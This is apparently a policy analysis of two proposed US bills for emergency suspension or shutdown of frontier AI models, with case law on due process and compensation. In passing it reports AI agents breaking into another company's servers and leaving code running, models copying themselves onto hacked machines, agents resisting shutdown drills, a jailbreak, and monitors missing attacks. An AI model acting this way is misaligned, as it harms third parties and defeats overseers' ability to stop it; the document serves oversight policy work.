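A capability is easiest to disable when it depends on a tool. If a model can browse the web only because the company's servers fetch pages for it, the company can turn off browsing in minutes. A skill the model learned in training, such as finding software flaws, is harder to disable because it is mixed in with everything else in the weights. The company can retrain the model to refuse certain requests, which takes time, or put a filter in front of it, as Anthropic did in June.

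Even a full shutdown of a model would not stop any programs its agent had left running on other people's machines. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers in July, so an order to stop the tests would not by itself have cleaned up the servers. An order against an agent should therefore also require the company to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys and warn the owners of any machines it entered. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

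The bill does not define "suspend" or "shut down", or explain how they differ. It should, because a company could otherwise claim to have shut a model down while its own researchers kept using it.

Any company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of what the system did). Investigators need both to work out what went wrong, and the company needs the weights to restart the model if the order was a mistake. But someone could steal the stored model, and the bill does not require the company to secure it. An order could require the company to encrypt the model and cut off staff access, as OpenAI did after the July incident.

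The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of law or the company's own terms of service. It does not make clear whether the company must then suspend the account. If it must, the Secretary could cut off a customer when there is no emergency, because the customer might break rules that the company wrote and may not want to enforce. The Secretary should be able to require a suspension only through an emergency order.

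### Building the controls in advance

A company cannot obey an order to use a control it never built. The June order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to issue a rule, within 90 days of enactment, requiring companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend accounts and shut the model down.

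Homeland Security must consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures (throttling a model, disabling a capability or moving customers to an earlier version), but it can decide against all of them. An official might then have no option between blocking accounts and stopping the model for everyone. Congress should require at least the ability to disable a capability and to move customers to an earlier version, since those two measures spare the most customers. The timetable also needs fixing, because the agency's voluntary standards for shutting down a model are not due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the rule they are supposed to help companies follow.

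The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain in their published safety plans how they respond to serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to stop a model.

Adam Thierer's warning that companies would stop competing on safety applies to this duty to build controls. He told Reason that the result could be "a sort of false baseline of safety". He compares AI with commercial drones, where he says years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the market. He also notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems.

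The best reply to Thierer is OpenAI's own record. The company overhauled its shutdown process only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A leading company could therefore have built a better shutdown process earlier, and competition had not led it to do so. This is unsurprising, because customers cannot see how a company contains its internal tests, and Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, was a bystander. The drone comparison is also weak, because a duty to build an off switch does not make anyone wait for approval before releasing a model.

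Thierer is right that companies could treat required controls as a box-ticking exercise. Homeland Security could reduce that risk by requiring drills, in which a company has to stop a test agent within a set time while the agent tries to keep going. Such tests find weaknesses that don't show up in a written plan. When Anthropic ran its own monitoring system against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the system missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

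### Internal use, training and derived models

An official may need to act before a model has any customers. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention training, but an order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act can cover both training and internal use. A company that stops a training run can later resume from its last checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained weights that it saves regularly, so it mainly loses time and the use of its chips. Such an order is hard to support with evidence, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until its training is finished.

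Under section 8(a)(3), an order can be limited to certain people, uses or means of access, and can depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards in place. In June, for example, Commerce could have barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to the public without a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak. It could have left Mythos 5 alone, so that Anthropic's vetted users kept their tools.

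Section 8(d) makes it hard to escape an order by changing the model, for example by retraining it slightly and selling it under a new name. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any version made by modifying the weights, including by further training, compression or merging with another model. It also covers any model developed after the order that was trained in substantial part using the first model's weights or outputs.

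Under the same rules, a model that a developer has retrained to remove the dangerous behavior also remains under the order until the Secretary lifts it. An order that applies only while a safeguard is missing avoids this, though Commerce's testers would still have to check the repair. The rule on outputs could also restrict more than the danger requires. Developers often train new models on the answers of earlier ones, so a single order could cover a company's later products unless the Secretary limits it.

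An order that covers derived models would also not bind every company that has one. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. That should include a cloud company that sells the model on the developer's behalf. It would not include an unrelated company that had copied the model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, even though the order describes that company's model. To restrict that company, Commerce would have to issue it a separate order, and could do so only if the company had itself trained a large enough model.

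### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer cannot recall weights it has already published, even if ordered to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, explains why the copies are hard to contain. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

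Stolen weights cause the same problem, and the developer cannot solve it by deleting its own copies. Training leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints, and Barnett concludes that nobody can yet reliably prove that every copy is gone. If a company has shared the weights with only a few partners, officials might recover those copies but could not be sure that nobody had made more. This also weakens the case for ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model, since deletion would destroy evidence without any proof that the danger is over.

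Barnett argues that governments should therefore prevent the training of such models, because restricting their use afterwards is much harder. An emergency power can do only part of that. If a model's weights are still private, the FRONTIER Act offers a useful way to act before their release, because it defines deployment to include letting outsiders copy a model. If the Secretary could show an imminent catastrophic risk, an order could block publication of the weights while allowing the hosted service to continue.

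Foreign models are a bigger gap. In July the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its new model Kimi, which had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one broad ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The FRONTIER Act might cover Moonshot if it used enough computing and did business with Americans, but Commerce could not enforce an order in Beijing. An American cloud company that downloaded the weights and rented out access would not be acting together with Moonshot, so an order against Moonshot would not bind it. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the cloud company only if the company met the bill's revenue test.

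A drafter could close part of the gap by letting officials order any company in the United States to stop hosting or distributing a named model, whoever developed it. The order would not reach private copies or hosts abroad, but it would remove the easiest ways to get access. That matters most against criminals who lack the chips or skill to run a large model themselves.

Open models also limit how long any order is useful. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. The gap may differ for a particular skill such as hacking. If the gap for hacking is similar, an order against a hosted model gives defenders a few months to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, and officials should use the time for that.

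### Deleting software from private computers

The nearest precedent for removing a dangerous program from machines that its maker does not control is a 2021 FBI operation. Early that year, hackers broke into email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left behind small programs that let them return. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained at the end of March. In April, with a court's approval, the FBI sent each remaining server a command that made it delete the program. The Justice Department (2021) acknowledged that the operation did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or remove anything else they had installed. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards.

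A second operation targeted hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. A court approved it in December 2023, and the government announced it the next month. According to an FBI affidavit that the Justice Department published, agents tested their commands on every affected type of router, limited the operation to devices in the United States, and asked for 14 days to complete it. Owners could restart their routers to undo the changes meant to prevent reinfection, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Later in 2024, the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 devices worldwide, and the network's operators tried and failed to stop it, according to the department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. In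 April 2026, the department announced the most recent use of the method, against Russian military hackers who had hijacked routers in more than 23 states.

The legal basis is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that since 2016 the rule has let a single judge approve remote searches and seizures across the country. The government must have probable cause and be investigating the crime of damaging computers, and the machines must be "damaged without authorization" and located in at least five federal court districts. James Dempsey, a legal scholar quoted in Lawfare, said the government "crossed a Rubicon" in 2021 by entering the computers of people not suspected of wrongdoing and telling them only afterwards.

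A similar warrant could work against a model that has copied itself onto hacked servers. It would not work against someone who has downloaded published weights, because a computer running software that its owner chose to install is not damaged. Even for hacked servers, the government would have to connect the copying to a crime. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, notes that no court has ruled on how the federal hacking law applies to frontier models. It cites a 1991 decision that upheld a conviction over a program that spread between computers without further direction from its creator, but the creator had released it on purpose. Congress could resolve the doubt by letting a judge approve deleting an AI model from any computer where it is running without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

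The technical problem would be harder with an AI model. The FBI could send commands through the hackers' own software, and it had time to test them. A model might have no delete command, might run differently on each machine, and might move while agents prepared. In another case, the FBI rerouted communications from Kelihos, a network of infected computers, to its own server. Using a similar method to cut a model's copies off from each other might be more practical than deleting each one.

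Published research offers little for the case where a model has spread around the world and these methods fail. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, examined three extreme options that the United States might attempt alone at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, many buildings would shield their computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
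- A global internet shutdown would cripple essential services, and the network has so many alternative routes that the shutdown probably would not be complete.
- A specialized AI that hunts the rogue one is still speculative and could itself escape control.

He concluded that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centers. A statute can authorize these measures, for example by letting officials order a data center to disconnect particular machines when nobody can identify or reach the developer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents, in which participants found that a key need was to identify who was responsible.

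### When stopping the model causes harm

Barnett expects restraint to become more disruptive as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. A shutdown could remove the system that a hospital uses to sort urgent scans or that a utility uses to predict demand. It could also help attackers if security teams depend on the same model. In June, security experts complained that the export order had hurt defenders in this way.

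Neither bill requires officials to weigh that harm when they issue an order. The AI Kill Switch Act has officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure during rulemaking instead. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary of Commerce consult only one official, who may not know which hospitals or power companies use the model. The drafter should require the Secretary to consult CISA and write down how the order would affect those operators. If an attack is under way, the Secretary could issue the order first and complete this step within a day.

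The official also needs ways to reduce the harm the order causes. If the danger comes from misuse, the order can exempt hospitals, utilities and vetted defenders, who are unlikely to be the attackers. Commerce eventually did something similar on 26 June, when it let a list of trusted organizations resume using Mythos 5. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline for compliance, which the Secretary could use to cut off new and anonymous accounts at once and give hospitals a day to switch systems.

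Exemptions are much riskier when the model is acting against its developer's wishes, because a hospital's copy may behave the same way. Critical users then need an earlier version or a backup system, and the company should move them to it before the shutdown if the danger allows even an hour's delay. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an agent unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes makes sense for an internal test. False alarms would cause outages if the same rule were applied automatically to a service that hospitals use, so a person should approve any stop that affects such users.

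### Who pays

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have long allowed it to destroy dangerous property without paying. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. One owner received $100 toward the cost of felling but nothing for the value of the trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that the state could destroy one kind of property to save another it considered more valuable to the public.

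In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court applied a similar principle to property that posed no danger in its owners' hands. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila so that the advancing Japanese could not use them. The government paid for the fuel but refused to pay for the terminals, and the Court upheld that refusal, seven to two. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss."

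An AI developer under a valid shutdown order would have a weaker claim to compensation than either owner, because it keeps the weights and may be able to use them again. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The law is less settled when the owner has done nothing wrong. In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had not decided whether the government must pay when police destroy an innocent person's property out of necessity. A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials seized the weights to run the model themselves.

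The Constitution therefore probably leaves compensation to Congress, and neither House bill mentions it. Without a compensation provision, even victims of an unnecessary order may get nothing. In 1989 the FDA blocked Chilean fruit for several days after finding traces of cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued over their losses, but the courts ruled against them because federal law protects the government from damages claims over officials' policy judgments.

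The government should compensate companies only for orders that a court or review board finds baseless. A model that earns $10 billion a year would lose almost $500 million in sales over the 18 days that the June order lasted. If the government had to cover such losses for every order, officials would hesitate to act, and the public would be paying companies whose own carelessness had caused the danger. Compensation should cover only direct costs such as refunds and emergency engineering, because lost profits would be too large and too easy to exaggerate.

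Hospitals and utilities have a better claim to compensation than developers, because they did not build the model and cannot repair it. Congress could reimburse their reasonable costs of switching to a backup, whether or not the order was valid, and let the government recover the money from the developer if it was. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep a fallback version ready, and operators would have less reason to resist an order.

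## Setting notice, hearings and time limits

A company that gets no compensation for a mistaken order depends on having the order lifted quickly. The Fifth Amendment sets the minimum procedure by barring the federal government from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". This usually means that officials must tell the owner what they plan to do and hear the owner's response before they act. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the owner afterward. The Supreme Court has defined the limits of that exception in cases about poultry, vitamins, racehorses, strip mines and banks, and the same limits would apply to an order against an AI model.

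### When the hearing can wait

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company, saying the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance let them destroy bad food on the spot. The company insisted on a hearing first, arguing that nothing was urgent because the poultry would keep for another three months. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the food. Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that officials would otherwise have to guard the barrels for as long as the dispute lasted, and that a guard might fail. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit to eat.

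The inspectors had also shut the entire warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods, until the company gave up the barrels. Peckham called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company had not pressed the point. An official who halted all of a developer's models to make it surrender one would repeat the inspectors' mistake.

In the 1908 ruling, the later hearing was a suit for damages against the officials themselves. Federal law now blocks most such claims, including those of the importers of Chilean fruit, so the ruling helps the government less than it seems to. An AI statute therefore has to create the later hearing itself.

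The Court extended the exception to a harmless product in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). The product, Nutrilite, was a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins, and its sellers used a booklet claiming it had cured or greatly helped ailments from ulcers to deafness. Officials found probable cause to think the booklet misled buyers, and between September and December 1948 the government seized Nutrilite eleven times, filing a lawsuit after each seizure. The company wanted a hearing on the probable-cause finding. Justice William Douglas wrote that it would get a full hearing in court, and that when only property is at stake a hearing "at some stage" is enough.

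Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found, largely on undisputed evidence, that the government brought so many cases in order to hurt the company's business before any reached trial, and Douglas did not address that finding. His opinion shows how little the Constitution alone protects a company from damage done while it waits for trial. But the agency in *Ewing* had decided only whether to recommend a lawsuit, so the case offers weaker support for letting an official shut down a model without going to court.

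Courts now start from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits after a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing with witnesses before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
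- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the agency had to show him a summary of its evidence and let him answer in writing before cutting off his benefits, doctors' reports settled most such cases, and he would receive full back payment if he later won. Back payment is the hardest of these reasons to apply to AI, because a developer that wins its hearing in week six does not recover six weeks of lost sales.

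### How soon the later hearing must come

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a harness horse trainer before a hearing but had to give him a prompt hearing afterward. The state's racing authorities had suspended John Barchi for 15 days in July 1976, after a urine test found a drug in one of his horses. Barchi denied any knowledge of it, and two lie detector tests supported him. The Court accepted the immediate suspension because an expert's test result gave the state probable cause. Barchi won because state law set no date for the later hearing and allowed another 30 days for a decision, so a trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove its case.

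Judges still enforce that rule. In 2021 the New York Racing Association barred the trainer Bob Baffert from its tracks after Medina Spirit, his Kentucky Derby winner, failed a drug test. Baffert sued on 14 June, and the judge heard the case on 12 July and then blocked the suspension (*NyRA vs Baffert ruling*, 2021). She did so because the association had never held a hearing, according to Associated Press' *Judge nullifies horse trainer Bob Baffert's N.Y. suspension* (2021).

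The government did better in a case about strip mines. Under a 1977 law, federal inspectors must stop surface mining at once if it creates an imminent danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* summarizes an early ruling for the mining companies, which held that 30-day stop orders without prior notice or hearing denied due process. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n* (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed, because an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court also thought the statute's test for issuing an order was specific enough to keep inspectors from acting arbitrarily. A vague trigger can therefore also weaken a statute's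 procedure, and the AI Kill Switch Act is open to that criticism because it defines "loss-of-control scenario" loosely.

The longest delay the Court has approved in this line of cases is 90 days. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted the president of an Iowa bank for lying to regulators. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him the next month without a hearing. The statute allowed the agency 30 days to hold one and another 60 to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously upheld that timetable. It considered the harm that delay does to the person, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was wrong. It added that a careful decision also served the banker, because a rushed agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

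The result in *Mallen* depended on the grand jury. Because an independent body had already found probable cause, the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. Under either House bill, no independent body would have examined the evidence against an AI model before an emergency order, so a government lawyer defending a 90-day wait could not rely on the main reason for the *Mallen* decision.

The history behind *Mallen* also shows the risk of providing no hearing. Congress first gave bank regulators this suspension power in 1966, with no hearing before or after suspension. A court struck the procedure down ten years later, and Congress added the post-suspension hearing in 1978.

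### Seeing the evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that does not know the case against it. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned an American company with Chinese owners that had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy uses for training. A committee that reviews foreign investments restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered the company to sell them, but neither gave it the reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to be told of the official action, to see the unclassified evidence behind it, and to rebut that evidence, though officials could keep classified material secret.

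The *Ralls* court also refused to let the government avoid due process merely by announcing in advance that it might take property (Ellison 2021, *Trust the Process*). Congress therefore could not cancel a developer's right to a hearing by warning everyone who trains a frontier model that an order may come.

Ellison goes further and argues that technology companies should get the unclassified reasons, and a chance to respond, before a president uses emergency economic powers against them. His example is the August 2020 order against TikTok, which the company said came with neither. The argument is strong in that case because the ban was not due to take effect for 45 days, which gave officials time to hear the company. It is much weaker when an AI agent is breaking into hospitals, because an hour's delay can let it break into another one.

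The hearing does not have to involve live witnesses. The Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's permission to carry calls to and from the United States in 2021, after about 18 months of written exchanges over the risk of Chinese government control. The company argued that it was entitled to a live hearing before a neutral judge, but in *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022) the D.C. Circuit applied the *Mathews* factors and found the written process sufficient. In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court likewise refused to require oral testimony in every case. Written evidence would suit most disputes over AI models, because test results and logs can settle them. Live questioning matters more when officials doubt the company's honesty, for example about when it first noticed what its AI agents were doing.

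### Applying the three factors to a shutdown

The private interest in a running model is mostly financial, and courts protect that less strictly than a welfare recipient's means of survival. But the sums are large, and a startup with a single model might not survive a long shutdown. Users have weaker rights than developers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew its approval of the home, because the order harmed them only indirectly. By that reasoning, a hospital that depends on a model could not demand a hearing when officials shut the model down. If Congress wants officials to hear from hospitals, it has to require that in the statute.

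An order based on a forecast carries a high risk of error, which a simple safeguard could reduce considerably. In June, officials could have sent Anthropic the exact prompts from Amazon's report and given its engineers a day to respond. They might still have issued the order, but they would first have heard the company's objection that weaker public models could do the same things. When a model is already attacking someone, the logs are clear evidence, and a day of argument would add little.

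How quickly the government needs to act also depends on the danger. It can usually wait a day to act on a flaw in a hosted model, because the company can block the technique that exploits it in the meantime, but it cannot wait during an active attack. Giving notice is also dangerous when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the developer could release them before the order arrives. Officials should be able to order a hold on publication without warning and give the company a hearing immediately afterwards. A mistaken hold does little harm, because the developer can publish a week late.

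The Constitution would therefore allow the government to issue an emergency order before holding a hearing when an attack is under way or a release of model weights is imminent. For a jailbreak or a worrying test result, a court could reasonably expect the government to at least call the developer, share the unclassified evidence and allow a short time to respond before issuing an order.

### The two bills' calendars

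The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act take very different approaches to time.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the order | None | Notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless imminence rules that out |
| Company's deadline to object | 48 hours after the order | 10 days after receiving a provisional order |
| Deadline for a decision | 5 days | 30 days |
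| If the Secretary misses it | The objection fails | The order continues, but no longer than day 45 |
| Who decides | The department that issued the order | The department that issued the order |
| Evidence for the company | No rule | Everything the Secretary relied on |
| When the first order ends | No date | Day 45, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Longer order | No separate stage | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
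| Request to lift the order | No procedure | Answer within 14 days |

The June order, which reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June, illustrates these deadlines. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have had until Sunday evening to petition, the day before its engineers first met Commerce officials. Homeland Security could have rejected the petition by doing nothing until the following Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing on the night of 12 June, but the Secretary would have had until 12 July to decide. The order ended on 30 June. Neither bill would have guaranteed the company a reasoned answer before then, unless it had asked the Secretary to lift the order under the FRONTIER Act, which requires an answer within 14 days.

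The AI Kill Switch Act has the more serious gaps. It does not require Homeland Security to give the company reasons or evidence, so the company could have to object within two days to a case it has not seen. It also sets no end date for an order. The rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident may imply that it should end when the danger does, but the company has no way to enforce that later. A company that finishes a repair on day 70 has missed both the two-day deadline for a petition and the 60-day deadline for going to court. A court might uphold this procedure by reading further steps into it, or Homeland Security might add them by rule, but Congress should not rely on either, given what happened to the 1966 bank law.

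The worst part of the design is that it treats silence as a denial, which lets officials defeat an objection without reading it. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the burden of delay on the Secretary. If a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, and the provisional order lapses on day 45 regardless. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order without materially different facts, a limit similar to the one the Supreme Court imposed in *SEC v. Sloan*.

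The FRONTIER Act also gives developers more protection than *Ralls* requires. The Secretary must give them all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material. The Secretary must also show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the test the nuclear regulator uses. Intelligence agencies would probably resist the disclosure rule. Congress could limit the rule to unclassified evidence, a summary of the rest, and access for company staff with security clearances.

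The Act's exception to prior notice is too easy to use. The Secretary can skip notice by deciding that the imminence of the risk "forecloses" it, but every order under the Act already requires an imminent risk, so a Secretary could give the same justification each time. The exception should apply only if serious harm is likely before a notice period would end. The Act should also state how long that period is, because an hour's notice might currently be enough.

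The hearing also comes too early for the developer to contest the final order. A developer can demand a hearing only on the provisional order, and Commerce may prepare its full technical assessment afterward. A final order can then restrict the model for 90 days based on evidence the developer has had no chance to answer, and so can each renewal. Giving the developer a week to reply in writing to any new assessment would fix this without much delay.

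The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to tell its users about an order and how it may affect them, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to publish only final orders, so a hospital that uses the system might not learn of a provisional order until its service stops.

### What 45 days costs

To illustrate the stakes of these time limits, suppose a hypothetical model earns $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day. A provisional order that stops it for the full 45 days would cost the developer about $62 million in sales. If the order would prevent a harm of $1 billion, the property threshold in the FRONTIER Act, it would break even when the chance of that harm is about 6.2%.

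Users lose money too. A company that pays $1 for an answer usually gains more than $1 from it, and it may have to stop work while it switches to another model. The table includes an assumed $2 of user losses for every $1 the developer loses.

| Model's yearly revenue | Losses counted | Cost of 45 days | Break-even chance, $1 billion harm | Break-even chance, $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
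| $500 million | Developer only | $62 million | 6% | 0.6% |
| $500 million | Developer and users | $185 million | 18% | 1.8% |
| $10 billion | Developer only | $1.2 billion | Never | 12% |
| $10 billion | Developer and users | $3.7 billion | Never | 37% |

For the largest models, a full 45-day shutdown costs more than the smallest property loss that can trigger the order, even if the loss is certain. Officials could justify an order for these models only if it restricted just part of the service or if they could point to a much larger harm. If the harm is 50 deaths rather than property loss, it comes to about $650 million, because federal agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of a rule. The break-even chance for the smaller model then rises to between 9% and 10%.

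The calculation probably overstates the developer's loss, because the developer saves on computing while the model is off and some customers buy its older models instead. It also assumes the order prevents all the harm. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, the order prevents less harm and the break-even chance rises.

### Setting each clock

Giving the company longer to object does the public almost no harm, because the order stays in force while the company prepares. The 48-hour limit therefore has no good justification. Ten days is reasonable for a large developer, but customers may need longer if Congress lets them object too.

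The notice period is harder to set. A day's notice lets the company point out a mistake before anyone loses service, and lets hospitals start moving to a backup. But if an attacker is using the model and news of the order leaks, the attacker also gets another day. A default of 24 hours, with the narrower exception for urgent cases, would have suited the jailbreak in June. A week would be too long for a flaw that outsiders could find.

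The time allowed for a decision matters most, and extending the illustration shows the trade-off. Suppose one order in three is a mistake, and a quick review ends mistaken orders on day 7 instead of day 40. The developer of the $500 million model saves 33 days of sales, or $45 million, when an order is mistaken, which averages $15 million across all orders. But a hurried reviewer will sometimes lift a sound order. If that leaves a 20% chance of a $1 billion harm, each such error costs $200 million on average. Quick review is then worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than about 11 wrongly lifted orders for every 100 sound ones. For a $10 billion harm, the limit falls to about one in 100.

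Congress can reduce this tension by splitting the decision in two. A reviewer outside the department could decide within five days whether the written evidence justified the emergency, as an aviation law judge does for a suspended pilot. The full hearing could follow within 30 days. A weak case like the one in June would probably fail at the early stage, while a difficult technical dispute would get the longer examination. The agency would have less certainty, because it would have to defend its evidence in the first week, while still collecting more.

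A shorter first order would put similar pressure on officials. If a provisional order lapsed after 15 days, as grid emergency orders do, Commerce would have to finish its testing by then, and might issue a poorly reasoned final order to meet the deadline or let a real danger return. The 45-day limit gives testers a realistic amount of time, but a company losing money every day may agree to unrelated demands from the Secretary during those six weeks. An early outside review would reduce the pressure on the company more safely than a shorter limit.

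A full provisional order followed by a 90-day final order would last 135 days, by which time the best open-weight models will typically have caught up in general ability. The FRONTIER Act allows unlimited renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding each time on current facts. That is better than the power that has kept the Campbell coal plant open, but the same official still judges whether the emergency continues. Congress could require a judge's approval for any order lasting more than six months. This would sacrifice some flexibility in responding to an irreparable danger, but the government ought to be able to prove such a danger by then.

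The deadline for answering a request to lift an order has to leave time to test the repair. A fourteen-day wait cost the $500 million model another $19 million, but Waymo's cars were again driving into closed construction zones within months of a software fix. If the Secretary had only three days, the testers might have to accept the company's own test results. A practical compromise is to restore service in stages, starting with vetted customers while testing continues, as Commerce did with Mythos 5.

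The FRONTIER Act also requires the Secretary to state in each order the conditions for ending it and any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions. This would have prevented much of the uncertainty in June. But the Secretary may keep the conditions vague to avoid being bound by what was written in the first hours of a crisis. Congress could let the Secretary revise the conditions once, within ten days and with stated reasons, and hold the department to them after that.

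## Court review and limits against misuse

Conditions in an order protect a developer only if someone outside the department can enforce them. Both House bills let a developer go to court, but a short order could end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### When a judge can act

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest lawsuit | As soon as the order issues | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims |
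| Deadline to sue | 60 days after the order | None stated |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Who can sue | The company under the order | Not limited to the developer |
| Test | None stated | Whether the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful |
| Timetable | None stated | Schedule within 10 days, then the greatest possible speed |

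General law would cover some points that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside an agency's order if it exceeds the statute, violates the Constitution or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An order fails the last test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence, but not merely because the judges would have decided differently. The D.C. Circuit would apply the test to the agency's file, since appeals courts do not hear witnesses, but the bill does not require Homeland Security to put its reasons in that file. Customers have no right to petition, so a company like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June export order, would need another way to challenge an order.

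The FRONTIER Act has clearer rules for court review, but review starts later. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court can review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If no final order follows, the bar is permanent. If Commerce had issued the June order under this bill, it could have kept Anthropic's models offline for the same 18 days, negotiated the same promises and lifted the order, and no judge could ever have ruled on whether the facts justified it. A Secretary could keep models offline this way for up to 45 days.

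Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic could have petitioned on the first night, but it probably would not have had a ruling in time. When the company challenged a Pentagon order in March 2026, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on its emergency request for a stay, which would have suspended the order during the case, and 200 days to decide the case itself on an expedited schedule. Judges can sometimes rule on an order that has already expired, as they did for the DC-10, but such a ruling only guides officials in the future and does not recover lost sales.

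### The case for and against delaying review

A judge who stays a sound order during an attack may be unable to undo the resulting harm. In the first days, the evidence may be a mass of logs that the department is still sorting. The delay in court review is short, and the developer can get a hearing inside the department.

Congress has delayed court review before. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a coal company asked a district court to stop mine regulators from enforcing a rule against it. The Supreme Court held that the company had to take its objections first to an independent commission and then to an appeals court.

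That precedent gives the FRONTIER Act limited support. The coal company was guaranteed access to a court before any penalty became final, and the commission was independent of the regulators. Under the Act, a provisional order could run its full term without review outside the department. Bank regulators have worked for decades under a rule that lets banks go straight to a judge.

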